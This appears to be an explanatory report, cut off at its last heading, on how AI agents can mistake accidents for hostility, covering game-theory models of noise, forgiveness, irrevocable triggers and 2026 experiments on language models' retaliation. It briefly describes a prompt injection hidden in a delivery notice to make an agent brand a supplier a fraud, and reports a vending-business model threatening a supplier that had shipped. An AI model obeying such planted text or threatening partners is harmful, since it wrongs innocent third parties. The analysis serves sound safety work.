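# How AI agents could mistake another agent's accidents for hostile acts

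## How one agent's accident can be read as an attack

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions of its own, such as sending messages, placing orders or moving money. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. These models read whatever input they receive, such as emails, web pages or database entries, and produce the next step. Agents increasingly deal with one another. When two agents deal with each other for long enough, one will eventually harm the other, and the harmed agent may punish it, for instance by cancelling an order or holding back goods. Punishment can protect cooperation by making cheating unprofitable, but it can also destroy cooperation when the harm was an accident or never happened.

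Purchasing provides a simple example. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of language models that bargain as buyer and seller, describes such agents as moving from supporting purchasing decisions to making purchases autonomously. Suppose two manufacturers each use an agent to buy parts and release outgoing shipments. Agent A's firm buys bearings from Agent B's firm and sells it castings, and the agents have agreed to ship every Monday. In any week, either agent could earn more by selling the promised stock to a higher bidder and sending the other an excuse. One Monday, Agent A receives a notice that the bearings will not arrive until Thursday, and it must decide whether Agent B cheated.

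### From event to response

Five steps lead from what happened at B's warehouse to what A does about it.

| Step | In the late-delivery case | Error that can enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The bearings leave B's warehouse on Monday, or fail to | Execution error: B ordered the shipment, but the warehouse had no stock |
| Record | A notice, email or tracking entry reaches A | Perception error: the goods left on time, but the carrier's feed shows a delay |
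| Interpretation | A works out which order, which date and which sender the record concerns | Perception error: the notice concerns another supplier's order, and A files it under B |
| Judgement of intent | A settles on a cause | Attribution error: a lorry broke down, and A concludes that B sold the stock |
| Response | A waits, asks, withholds castings or ends the contract | Earlier errors turn into harm |

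Game theorists call an act a defection when it gains at a partner's expense, or breaks cooperation, in a situation where both could do well by cooperating. In an execution error, an agent means to cooperate but ends up defecting. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a mathematical paper on cooperation through reputation, gives a lack of resources as one cause, which fits the empty warehouse. In a perception error, an agent cooperates but the other agent records a defection. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) distinguish the two by their consequences. A badly executed move changes the outcome of the round, while a misperception does not. A's production line really stands idle until Thursday after an execution error, but after a perception error the bearings may be on A's loading dock while A's files show them as missing.

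A can have every fact about the delivery right, including that the bearings are late, and still misjudge why they are late. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, trace one form of this attribution error to how designers build learning agents. A common design represents the situation only by the moves that the players carried out. Such an agent cannot represent the possibility that its partner meant to cooperate and something went wrong, so it treats every act as intended and retaliates too much. Their alternative keeps a separate estimate of what the partner intended and treats the observed act as noisy evidence about it.

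An agent's past behaviour can also help show whether it meant harm. Au and Nau draw on a British officer's story from the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets when a salvo arrived. It did no damage, and a German soldier climbed back up to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology convinced the British because it fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then. Agent A can similarly consider B's record of punctual Mondays, B's explanation, and what happens on the next few Mondays.

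But B can apologise only if it knows that something went wrong. If the fault lies in the carrier's feed, B believes that it shipped on time and has nothing to explain. A then withholds its castings, which looks to B like an unprovoked attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse this situation in conflicts between states and other groups. A party has reason to excuse a hostile reply only if it knows that its adversary misread a peaceful act. They call uncertainty about what the other side perceived "misunderstanding", and distinguish it from mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. (Their "misperception" is wider than perception error as defined above, because it includes a low-level commander acting more aggressively than the leaders wanted, which is an execution error in this report.) B must now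 go through the same five steps, with A's withheld castings as the event.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Researchers usually study such exchanges with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Au and Nau and Mahadew and Shock both use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as common values. In the purchasing case they look like this, with A's payoff first:

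| | B ships on time | B sells the stock elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **A ships on time** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A sells the stock elsewhere** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two agents met only once, A would score more by selling elsewhere whatever B did. A would get 5 points instead of 3 if B shipped, and 1 instead of 0 if B did not. B would also score more by cheating, so both would end up with 1 point when they could have had 3 each. Taking turns cheating would not help either, because they get 5 points in total when one cheats and 6 when both cooperate.

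In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, so an agent that cheats this week can lose its partner's cooperation next week. In Au and Nau's version, neither player knows how many rounds there will be, so neither can plan to cheat safely in the last one. The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

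Tit-for-tat copes badly with accidents. Suppose both agents play it and both ship on time for two weeks. In week three B's lorry breaks down. In week four A copies the apparent defection and withholds its castings, while B copies A's good conduct in week three and ships. In week five A ships again and B withholds. They keep alternating, each punishing the other for the previous punishment, and each averages 2.5 points a week instead of the 3 it used to earn. Another accident can end the feud by chance, or it can lead both agents to defect every week for 1 point each. A perception error in week three would start the same feud, but A would have received its full 3 points that week and would then have punished B even though B had shipped as usual.

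The strategy responds to the recorded act without judging intent, which makes it easy to analyse and also explains why one broken lorry can have such a large effect. The players in the basic game also can't talk to each other, whereas a real purchasing agent could ask the carrier, write to B, or wait until Thursday and see.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

An agent that judges intent can mistake a harmless or accidental act for a hostile one, which is a false alarm, or mistake a hostile act for a harmless or accidental one, which is a miss. How often each occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of all acts that are hostile. As an invented example, suppose that A receives 1,000 late notices from its suppliers over several years, and that someone later establishes whether each was hostile.

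| | A judges it hostile | A judges it harmless or accidental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cheated** | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| **Supplier did not cheat** | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The false-alarm rate, the share of non-hostile acts that A judged hostile, is 95 in 950, or 10%. The miss rate is 10 in 50, or 20%. Even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, 95 of A's 135 accusations fall on suppliers who did nothing wrong, because honest delays far outnumber dishonest ones. If the table covered every delivery, including punctual ones, the base rate would be much lower than 5%.

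Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that in cyberwarfare a defender may correctly detect an attack but blame the wrong attacker. This mistake does not fit into the four cells. If a rival of B's forged the delay notice, there was a hostile act, but an agent that punishes B has raised a false alarm about B and missed the forger.

### Four sources of error in AI agents

An adversarial input is data designed to make a model reach a wrong conclusion. One kind, prompt injection, hides instructions in text an agent reads. For example, a line in the delivery notice could tell any agent processing it to classify B as a fraud. The injection enters the chain at the record and can steer every later step because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains.

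Other errors occur without an attacker, when the agent interprets its input. A hallucinated observation is an event or fact that the agent treats as observed although it is absent from the agent's input. For example, A might proceed as if B had admitted to selling the bearings, when B sent no such message. A misparsed observation is a real input whose content, source, time or format the agent misreads. A might take an expected arrival date as proof of arrival, find no bearings and suspect theft. Similarly, one model in *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulated vending business, threatened a supplier that had shipped the goods.

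A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model met in training or testing and those in which people use it. It mainly affects how an agent judges intent. If most late notices in A's training came from cheats, A may suspect B of cheating during a port strike that delays everyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers that arise when AI systems interact, lists other agents' actions and adaptations as a key source of such shifts.

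Correlated errors are errors that occur together more often than they would if each system erred independently. They can arise at any step done by copies of one model, and they repeat the same fault along many chains at once, so a hundred buyers might drop B on the same morning. If A consults a second copy as a check, that copy may make the same mistake.

People make many of these mistakes too. Clerks fall for forged letters, misread dates and misjudge partners in an unfamiliar trade. But nobody can copy a clerk exactly, so a swindler has to deceive each one separately. Someone who finds a sentence that fools one AI agent can rehearse it on a copy, then send it to every agent built on the same model. NIST makes the related point that a weakness in a foundation model, a large general model on which developers build many products, can affect a wide range of applications and users. "AI-specific"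 therefore describes how these errors arise and spread. Whether AI agents misjudge intent more often than people do is a separate and harder question.

### Punishment that no one can call off

Suppose A responds to the notice by holding back one week's castings. On Thursday the bearings arrive with the carrier's breakdown report, and A resumes shipping. Each firm has lost a few points at most because of the mistake. Now suppose the two firms had instead tied their deposits to an automatic contract, which seizes B's deposit and closes the account as soon as A registers a breach. The same report arrives on Thursday, but it cannot reverse the seizure or reopen the account. This is irrevocable retaliation, a punishment that cannot be called off once triggered, even if the trigger proves mistaken.

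Its usual counterpart in game theory is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) notes that the strategy treats accidental and intended deviations alike and forgives neither. If every round carries some chance of an accident, one will happen eventually, so *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) calls a grim player's switch to permanent defection inevitable under noise. If each firm's score falls from 3 points a week to 1 with fifty weeks left, each loses 100 points, and that loss depends on how many weeks remain rather than on how serious the original delay was.

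People still have a reason to build such systems, because a threat deters better if its target cannot hope to talk its way out afterwards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people an incentive to hand them to AI agents. Its example is Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. There would have been little chance to override the system once something had triggered it, which made the threat believable but would also have made a false alarm very hard to correct.

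An agent that never retaliates can be exploited. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of deterrence, the attacker gains by attacking unless it expects a response. If Agent B learns that A accepts every excuse, B can sell the bearings elsewhere each week and collect 5 points while A collects 0. Au and Nau still conclude that it is worthwhile for an agent to wait a few rounds before judging its partner, because the agent gives up only a few points if the partner really has turned hostile, whereas cooperation may be hard to restore if the agent wrongly ends it. That conclusion suits a game in which no single round can ruin a player, but it would suit A much less well if A had paid B for a year's bearings in advance.

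## What mathematical models say about errors and retaliation

Game theorists have worked out how much forgiveness lets an agent avoid both long feuds and exploitation, at least in simple games where errors happen at random.

### Tit-for-tat with rare errors

Suppose that Agent A and Agent B both play tit-for-tat, and that each week either agent has a small chance e of getting its move wrong. The agent may fail to carry out the move it intended, or it may misread what its partner did the week before. A's move in any week is then an imperfect copy of B's move one week earlier, which was itself an imperfect copy of A's move the week before that. The chain of copies runs back to the first week, when both agents meant to ship. Each link flips the move with probability e, so the chance that A ships in week t is

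½ + ½ (1 − 2e)^t

The second term shrinks towards zero however small e is. A's chance of shipping falls to 75% after about 34 weeks with an error rate of 1%, and after about 346 weeks with an error rate of 0.1%. In both cases it eventually settles at 50%. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

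B's move in the same week comes from a separate chain of copies, so in the long run the four outcomes (both ship, only A ships, only B ships, neither ships) are equally common. Each agent averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a week instead of 3, which matches the general formula in Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

This result assumes that errors run in both directions, so an intended defection sometimes comes out as cooperation and ends a feud by chance. That seems unlikely in the purchasing case, because lorry breakdowns are more common than accidental deliveries. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) concentrates on errors that only turn cooperation into defection. Two tit-for-tat players then do even worse, because later errors leave both of them defecting permanently.

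### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it also cooperates after a defection with some probability q. A higher q ends feuds sooner but punishes cheating less often, so the best choice is the highest q at which the other player still can't gain by cheating.

Suppose that A plays this strategy and B cheats once before returning to honest shipping. B earns 5 points in the week it cheats. The next week, A either forgives, with probability q, and B earns 3 points, or withholds its castings, and B earns nothing. B's total over the two weeks averages 5 + 3q, compared with 6 for shipping both times, so cheating once gains B nothing if q is at most one third. B could also cheat every week, earning 5 points when A forgives and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. Honest play earns 3 points a week, so constant cheating gains B nothing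 if q is at most one half. The highest q at which neither kind of cheating benefits B is therefore one third. Boerlijst and colleagues use the same rate, with a generous player that reciprocates two-thirds of defections.

When two generous players meet, an accident leads on average to two acts of retaliation before one of them forgives. With a 1% error rate, each player defects in about 3% of weeks, compared with half under tit-for-tat. Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity can remedy tit-for-tat's weakness without exposing the player to exploitation.

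The safe rate depends on the payoffs, however. If cheating earned B 5.5 points instead of 5, the same calculation would give one sixth instead of one third. An agent that underestimates how much its partner could gain by cheating will forgive too often, and the partner can exploit this.

### Why apologies repair only some errors

A generous player forgives at random, regardless of who started the trouble. A contrite tit-for-tat player tracks blame by giving each side a good or bad standing. A player that cooperates is in good standing, and a player that defects keeps its good standing only if it was punishing a partner in bad standing. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not, so after defecting by accident it accepts one round of punishment without retaliating.

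The table applies this strategy to the late bearings. Both agents are contrite, and the error happens in week three.

| Week | Execution error: B's lorry breaks down | Perception error: A's feed wrongly shows a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A ships, B fails to | Both ship, but A records a defection |
| 4 | A withholds, B ships | A withholds, B ships |
| 5 | Both ship | A ships, B withholds |
| 6 | Both ship | A withholds, B ships |
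| 7 | Both ship | A ships, B withholds |

When the lorry breaks down, both agents know that B defaulted. B ships in week four while A punishes it, and the dispute ends. When the feed is wrong, B doesn't know that A thinks it defaulted, so it puts A in bad standing for withholding the castings and punishes A in week five. A regards its own week-four action as fair punishment, so it sees B's reply as a fresh offence. Herrera and Kydd point out that each player believes throughout that it is in good standing. The agents lose as much as they would in an ordinary tit-for-tat feud.

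How well contrition works also depends on the partner's strategy. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) studied errors in carrying out moves. It found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrition was even more effective among players that had adapted.

Some strategies recover from a perception error without determining who was to blame. A player of Pavlov cooperates if both sides made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If A misreads B's shipment in week three, A alone defects in week four, both defect in week five, and both cooperate again from week six. But against a partner that always cheats, Pavlov cooperates every other week and gets nothing in those weeks. It also barely deters cheating at the payoffs used here, because a cheat earns 5 points and then 1, the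 same total as two honest weeks at 3. Any chance that the relationship will end before the second week makes cheating the better choice. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore propose a "prudent" version that resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. A cheat then earns 7 points over three weeks instead of 9, and the strategy still recovers from both kinds of error.

Herrera and Kydd compared nine strategies in a computer tournament with a 10% chance of each kind of error. Mutual cooperation was worth 5 points and mutual defection 2. Contrite tit-for-tat averaged only 2.17 points against a copy of itself, hardly better than constant mutual defection, and grim trigger averaged 2.03. A new strategy, which they called Don't Look Back in Anger, averaged 3.89 against itself. It retaliates when a partner exploits it, but returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual punishment,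 or when it has just exploited its partner and then been exploited in return. This leniency lowers its score against a partner that always defects. It scored 1.67 points against such a partner, while tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates after two defections in a row, scored 1.99.

### When an alarm justifies retaliation

These strategies respond to moves according to fixed rules. An agent could instead estimate the probability that an act was hostile, and retaliate only if that probability is high enough. It would calculate this using Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate of hostile acts with the reliability of the evidence.

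Suppose that 1% of all acts by A's partners are hostile, that A's detector raises an alarm for 95% of the hostile ones, and that its false-alarm rate is 5%. Of 10,000 acts, 100 are hostile and 95 of those set off an alarm. Of the 9,900 harmless ones, 495 also set off an alarm. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about 10 harmless acts would set off an alarm, and 95 alarms out of 105 would be right, or about 91%. In general, for base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the probability that an alarm is right is

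p = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Whether 91% is good enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let W be the cost of wrongful retaliation against a harmless partner, and M the cost of letting a hostile act pass. If A retaliates, it risks an expected loss of (1 − p)W. If it holds back, it risks an expected loss of pM. Retaliation is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

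p > W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, an alarm has to be right more than half the time to justify retaliation. If wrongful retaliation is ten times as harmful, the alarm must be right more than 10/11 (90.9%) of the time. The detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% falls just short, at 90.6%. The next table shows how low the false-alarm rate has to be in other cases, with the detection rate kept at 95%.

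| Cost of wrongful retaliation | An alarm must be right more than | Highest false-alarm rate if 1% of acts are hostile | Highest false-alarm rate if 0.1% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a miss | 50% | 0.96% | 0.095% |
| 10 times a miss | 90.9% | 0.096% | 0.0095% |
| 100 times a miss | 99.0% | 0.0096% | 0.00095% |

Even a detector that caught every hostile act would raise the highest permissible rate by only about a twentieth. The base rate and the losses from errors matter far more than detection. M is especially hard to measure because when A lets one theft pass, it loses that week's bearings, and B may also learn that A is an easy target.

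That last point matters because a partner can adapt to the detector. Acemoglu and Wolitzky arrive at the same cutoff in a model of deterrence where the attacker chooses how often to attack. The defender catches every attack but sometimes mistakes peace for an attack. In equilibrium, attacks are just frequent enough that the defender is indifferent between retaliating after an alarm and holding back. If W is ten times M, attacks occur about 1% of the time when the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and a third of the time when it is 5%. More false alarms lead to more real attacks, since each alarm is weaker evidence and the defender would otherwise stop responding to it. The probability of retaliation after an alarm also rises, because a potential attacker that may be punished anyway has less reason to behave well, and it takes a stronger threat to deter it. An agent's designer who measures a base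 rate of 1% and then installs a worse detector can't assume that the base rate will stay at 1%.

### The cumulative risk of an irrevocable trigger

The rule above covers one decision. An irrevocable punishment also depends on how many decisions the agent makes, because a single false alarm is enough to set it off. If an agent has a false-alarm rate f and deals with T harmless acts, the chance that it avoids every false alarm is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one wrongful trigger is therefore

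1 − (1 − f)^T

If an agent has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per interaction, its risk of wrongly triggering retaliation at least once is about 10% over 100 interactions and 63% over 1,000. Over 10,000 interactions, a wrongful trigger is practically certain. If two partners both use such a trigger and err independently, the risk that at least one retaliates wrongly over 1,000 interactions is 86%. To keep one agent's risk below 1% over 1,000 interactions, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

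W is also higher when retaliation cannot be reversed. In the earlier example, each firm lost 100 points over fifty weeks when cooperation ended wrongfully, so W would be 100. If B's cheating lost A only the 3 points it would have earned that week, A would need to be more than 97% sure that B had cheated before it retaliated. If 1% of acts are hostile and A detects 95% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.03%. If A withheld castings for just one week, W would be much lower and A could act on weaker evidence.

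### An agent that infers intentions

Mahadew and Shock built an agent that estimates its partner's intentions as it plays. In their version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses a move, and chance then flips it with a fixed probability, called the noise level. The agent observes only the resulting moves. It has a fixed, correct model of the noise, and it learns how its partner's intentions respond to earlier rounds. It uses this to estimate the probability that the partner will mean to cooperate again after a round in which both players meant to, which Mahadew and Shock call a cooperative prior.

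Suppose that the noise level is 10%, that the cooperative prior is 0.907 and that the agent sees one defection. The probability that this was an accident is the chance that the partner meant to cooperate and slipped, divided by the chance of seeing a defection for any reason:

(0.1 × 0.907) / (0.1 × 0.907 + 0.9 × 0.093) = 52%

The agent forgives by a narrow margin. In general, a single defection is more likely to be an accident than an attack if the prior probability that the other agent is cooperative is greater than 1 minus the noise level.

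An agent that considers several rounds together can be more tolerant. The forgiveness condition in Mahadew and Shock compares two explanations for the last h rounds: the partner meant to cooperate in all of them, or it was hostile in all of them. With cooperative prior p and noise level ε, the largest number of defections that the agent attributes to accident is

½ [h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)], rounded down

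In an example with five rounds, 10% noise and a cooperative prior of 0.95, the chance of five cooperative intentions in a row is 0.95^5, or 77%, so the odds start at about 3.4 to 1 in the partner's favour. At 10% noise, a friendly partner is nine times as likely as a hostile one to be seen cooperating, and a hostile partner is nine times as likely to be seen defecting. Each observed cooperation multiplies the odds by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. After two defections and three cooperations, the odds are about 31 to 1 that the partner is friendly, so the agent forgives the defections. After three defections and two cooperations, the odds are almost 3 to 1 that the partner is hostile, so the agent does not forgive them.

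That tolerance depends partly on which explanations the agent compares. The comparison leaves out a partner that means to defect in one round and cooperates in the others. If the agent also considers such partners, and forgives only when its partner more likely than not meant to cooperate all five times, it can forgive just one defection in this example.

Mahadew and Shock tested the agent in games of 5,000 rounds, with 30 repetitions at each of six noise levels from 0% to 25%. The agent played against a copy of itself, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. For comparison, they also tested an agent that treated every observed move as intended. Both agents used active inference, a method in which an agent chooses moves partly for their expected payoff and partly for what they will reveal about the other player.

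In self-play, the intention-reading agent did better than the comparison agent at 5% noise, and the two were close at 10%. Between 10% and 15%, the intention-reading agent's cooperation collapsed, while the comparison agent's declined gradually. The table shows what the agents had learned after 500 rounds and how often both sides cooperated over the whole game.

| Noise level | Cooperative prior | Chance of five cooperative intentions in a row | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Mutual cooperation |
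|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 79% | 2 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 61% | 2 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 26% | 2 | 25% |

The collapse happened because retaliation for accidents provoked real hostility. A run of accidents leads one agent to conclude wrongly that the other is hostile, so it starts defecting on purpose. The other agent correctly recognises this as hostility and retaliates on purpose too. Both then learn from these rounds that cooperation rarely lasts, which makes them quicker to retaliate next time. The agents had not become worse at telling accidents from hostility, since even at 15% noise a friendly partner would stay within the limit of two defections 97% of the time.

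The collapse did not occur against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forms no beliefs that could deteriorate. Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage for the intention-reading agent in these games, but it seems to be small. In the shorter runs they used to choose settings, the selected versions of the two agents scored within 0.05 points a round of each other at every noise level. Both agents learned to exploit Pavlov whenever there was any noise, and the comparison agent did slightly better because it was less forgiving.

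The noise level at which cooperation collapses also depends on the agents' starting expectations and how they learn. At 15% noise, agents that began by expecting their partner to reciprocate still cooperated 71% of the time, compared with 14% for agents that began by expecting defection. The speed of learning mattered even in the trial runs at 5% noise, where agents that planned five rounds ahead cooperated 82% of the time if they revised their model of the partner every 50 rounds, but only 16% of the time if they revised it every five. The 10% to 15% range is therefore not a general limit for AI agents. More generally, an agent can do well against a fixed strategy and still fail against a copy of itself, so tests against fixed strategies alone would miss the problem.

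### Conflicts that start with a misread signal

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that misreading can cause lasting conflict even between parties that, unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, have no reason to cheat. In their model, two parties take turns moving first, and each would rather answer peace with peace. But each fears that the other may be a "bad" type that always acts aggressively, and the party moving second has a small chance of mistaking a peaceful move for an aggressive one.

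If both parties can see how a move was read, they eventually reach lasting peace. This happens because the party whose peaceful move was misread excuses the hostile reply and keeps making peaceful moves until the other side reads one correctly.

If only the party moving second knows what it saw, a single early mistake can cause permanent conflict. Suppose the second party misreads a peaceful opening and responds aggressively on its next turn. The first party doesn't know about the mistake, so it becomes more suspicious and responds aggressively too. If the evidence damages both sides' trust enough, neither tries peace again. Since both are now acting as a hostile party would, they learn nothing about each other from further rounds.

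In one model, parties that remember only the most recent move alternate between conflict and peace. After enough time has passed, an ongoing conflict is weak evidence about who is hostile, since an accident could have started it at any time. One side then tries a peaceful move, and cooperation resumes until the next mistake. When mistakes are very rare, an apparently aggressive move is stronger evidence of hostility, so each conflict lasts longer. The share of time spent in conflict therefore stays above zero even as the error rate approaches zero.

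For A and B, these results suggest that a delivery record both agents can read may help more than a slightly more accurate private one. If B could see that A's feed showed a delay, it would know why the castings had stopped and could send proof of shipment. The model is simplified, though, in that its parties care only about the current round and never mistake aggression for peace.

### Errors that do not behave like random noise

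All these calculations depend on an error rate, and the models usually assume that the rate is known and constant and that errors are independent of one another. Mahadew and Shock gave the true noise level to their intention-reading agent but not to the comparison agent, so part of any advantage may come from that information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the parties know how often misperceptions occur and that each one is independent of the last. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* allows error rates of any size but keeps them fixed, and it assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of each player, which rules out the kind of private disagreement that defeats contrite tit-for-tat.

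AI agents' errors can break each of these assumptions. During a port strike, A's false-alarm rate might rise from 0.1% to 5%. At a base rate of 1%, its alarms would be right 16% of the time instead of 91%, but A would keep trusting them as much as before unless it noticed the change. An attacker can do more damage by finding a message that reliably makes A see hostility. A's average error rate on ordinary messages doesn't predict its response to that message.

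Dependent errors distort the evidence differently, by making one fault look like several. Suppose a fault in the carrier's feed shows three on-time deliveries as late. An agent using the five-round calculation would treat these as three separate pieces of evidence, each dividing the odds by nine, and would decide that B was hostile. But the second and third reports added nothing, because all three came from the same fault. Rereading a notice, or passing it to another copy of the same model, can also lead an agent to count the same evidence more than once.

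Shared errors also change how the cumulative formula should be interpreted. Imagine 1,000 copies of one agent, each handling one harmless act with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy retaliates wrongly is 63%, and usually only a few do. If all the copies always err together, the chance of any wrongful retaliation is only 0.1%, but when it happens, all 1,000 retaliate at once. The average number of wrongful retaliations is one in both cases, but if the copies act for a supplier's customers, the supplier could more easily survive losing one customer than all of them.

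## Experiments in which language models face accidental defections

The strategies in the previous section are written rules, so anyone can work out how a player following one will respond to an accidental defection. A language model's response depends instead on its training and the wording of its prompt, so researchers have to present it with a defection to see what it does. In 2026, researchers asked models for their next move after each possible outcome and also inserted accidental defections into games between models.

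### How long five models would feud over one misread move

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They called the moves L and R to avoid the game's usual wording. For their main results, they described one situation at a time to each model and asked for its next move. The situations were the first round and the four possible outcomes of a previous round, and each model answered each question 50 times. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

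| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

Four of the five models always retaliated against a partner that had just exploited them. They differed much more in what they did after defecting themselves, and this largely determines how long a feud lasts.

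Pal and colleagues did not add errors to these games, but their figures can be used to calculate what one error would do. The next table shows this calculation, which is not one of their results. Two copies of the same model have been shipping to each other. In week three, copy A misreads B's shipment as a defection, and neither copy makes another mistake. The last column shows the most likely course of events, based on the answers Claude Sonnet 4 gave when the prompt also told it to "play like a pro".

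| Week | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, "play like a pro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both ship, but A records a defection | Both ship, but A records a defection | Both ship, but A records a defection |
| 4 | A withholds, B ships | A withholds, B ships | A withholds, B ships |
| 5 | Neither ships | A ships, B withholds | Neither ships |
| 6 | Neither ships | A withholds, B ships | Both ship |
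| 7 | Neither ships | A ships, B withholds | Both ship |

GPT-4o cooperates only after a round in which both sides cooperated, so it behaves like grim trigger and never resumes cooperation after a misread shipment. One such error lowers each firm's score by 2 points a week from week five onwards.

Claude Sonnet 4 plays a strategy that game theorists call Forgiver, but after a misreading, two copies of it can end up taking turns defecting, just as two tit-for-tat players do. This happens because each copy cooperates after its own defection and defects after its partner's. Another misreading would end this feud only if the copy that has just suffered a defection mistook it for cooperation. Either copy can start a feud, so if misreadings in both directions kept occurring at a low, constant rate, the two copies would spend about two-thirds of their time feuding.

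With the added instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated after its own defection in 5 of 50 trials, and it still cooperated after every mutual defection. This behavior is close to the Pavlov strategy, so the two copies have a 90% chance of shipping to each other again by week six.

The other three models recover after a delay that varies by chance. Counting from A's first act of retaliation, two copies of GPT-5 would need about three weeks on average to return to mutual cooperation, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would need between nine and ten. Llama 3.3 has a 26% chance of ignoring the apparent defection, and otherwise needs about four weeks. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only fifty trials. For example, Gemini's 42% rate of cooperation after mutual defection could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, so its average delay could be anywhere from about 6 to 18 weeks.

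This calculation assumes that a model considers only the previous round. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, some of the answers changed considerably. Llama 3.3 forgave a first exploitation in 38 of 50 trials instead of 13, and it retaliated in every trial only if the partner had exploited it twice in a row. Claude Sonnet 4 became less forgiving in one respect, defecting after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

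Small changes in the prompt's wording mattered just as much. When the prompt mentioned that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, Llama 3.3 stopped forgiving and cooperated only after a round in which both players had cooperated. When the prompt included "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4 defected every time, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in most situations. A firm could easily give its purchasing agent a similar instruction. Finding out how forgiving an agent is therefore requires testing the model with the prompt it will use.

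### Telling a model that mistakes happen

The prompts in that experiment did not mention accidents, so the models had no particular reason to consider them. Pal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 at first behaved much like GPT-4o, refusing to cooperate again after a single defection. When the prompt added that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 became willing to resume cooperation. Adding this warning is an easy way to make an unforgiving agent more forgiving, although a player that defects deliberately could also benefit from it.

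Noise can also expose weaknesses in strategies that models design in advance. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies in ordinary language and then turn them into computer programs that played one another. Noise made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs defect against each other more often and earn less. Some ways of prompting the model improved the programs' results.

In many real markets, agents choose a quantity or a price, so they can depart from cooperation by a little or a lot. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied agents built on Google's Gemini Pro that repeatedly chose how much to bid or produce. The researchers used the agents' choices and written reasoning to estimate how much weight each agent gave to the others' profits. That weight fell almost to zero immediately after an opponent departed from cooperation.

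The equations that Yao and colleagues fitted to this behaviour also describe how relations recover. The weight an agent gives to others' profits shrinks as the last round approaches, and it is lower when the agent can't see what each opponent does. The opponent's latest departure is the only part of its past conduct that affects this weight, so the weight can rise again as soon as the opponent returns to its cooperative level. A separate tendency to match the opponent's quantity lasts longer. It fades gradually, or faster if the opponent makes amends by producing less than its cooperative share. The equations contain no term for whether the departure was intended, so a typing error in an order would have the same effect as an attempt to cheat.

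### Messages after a defection

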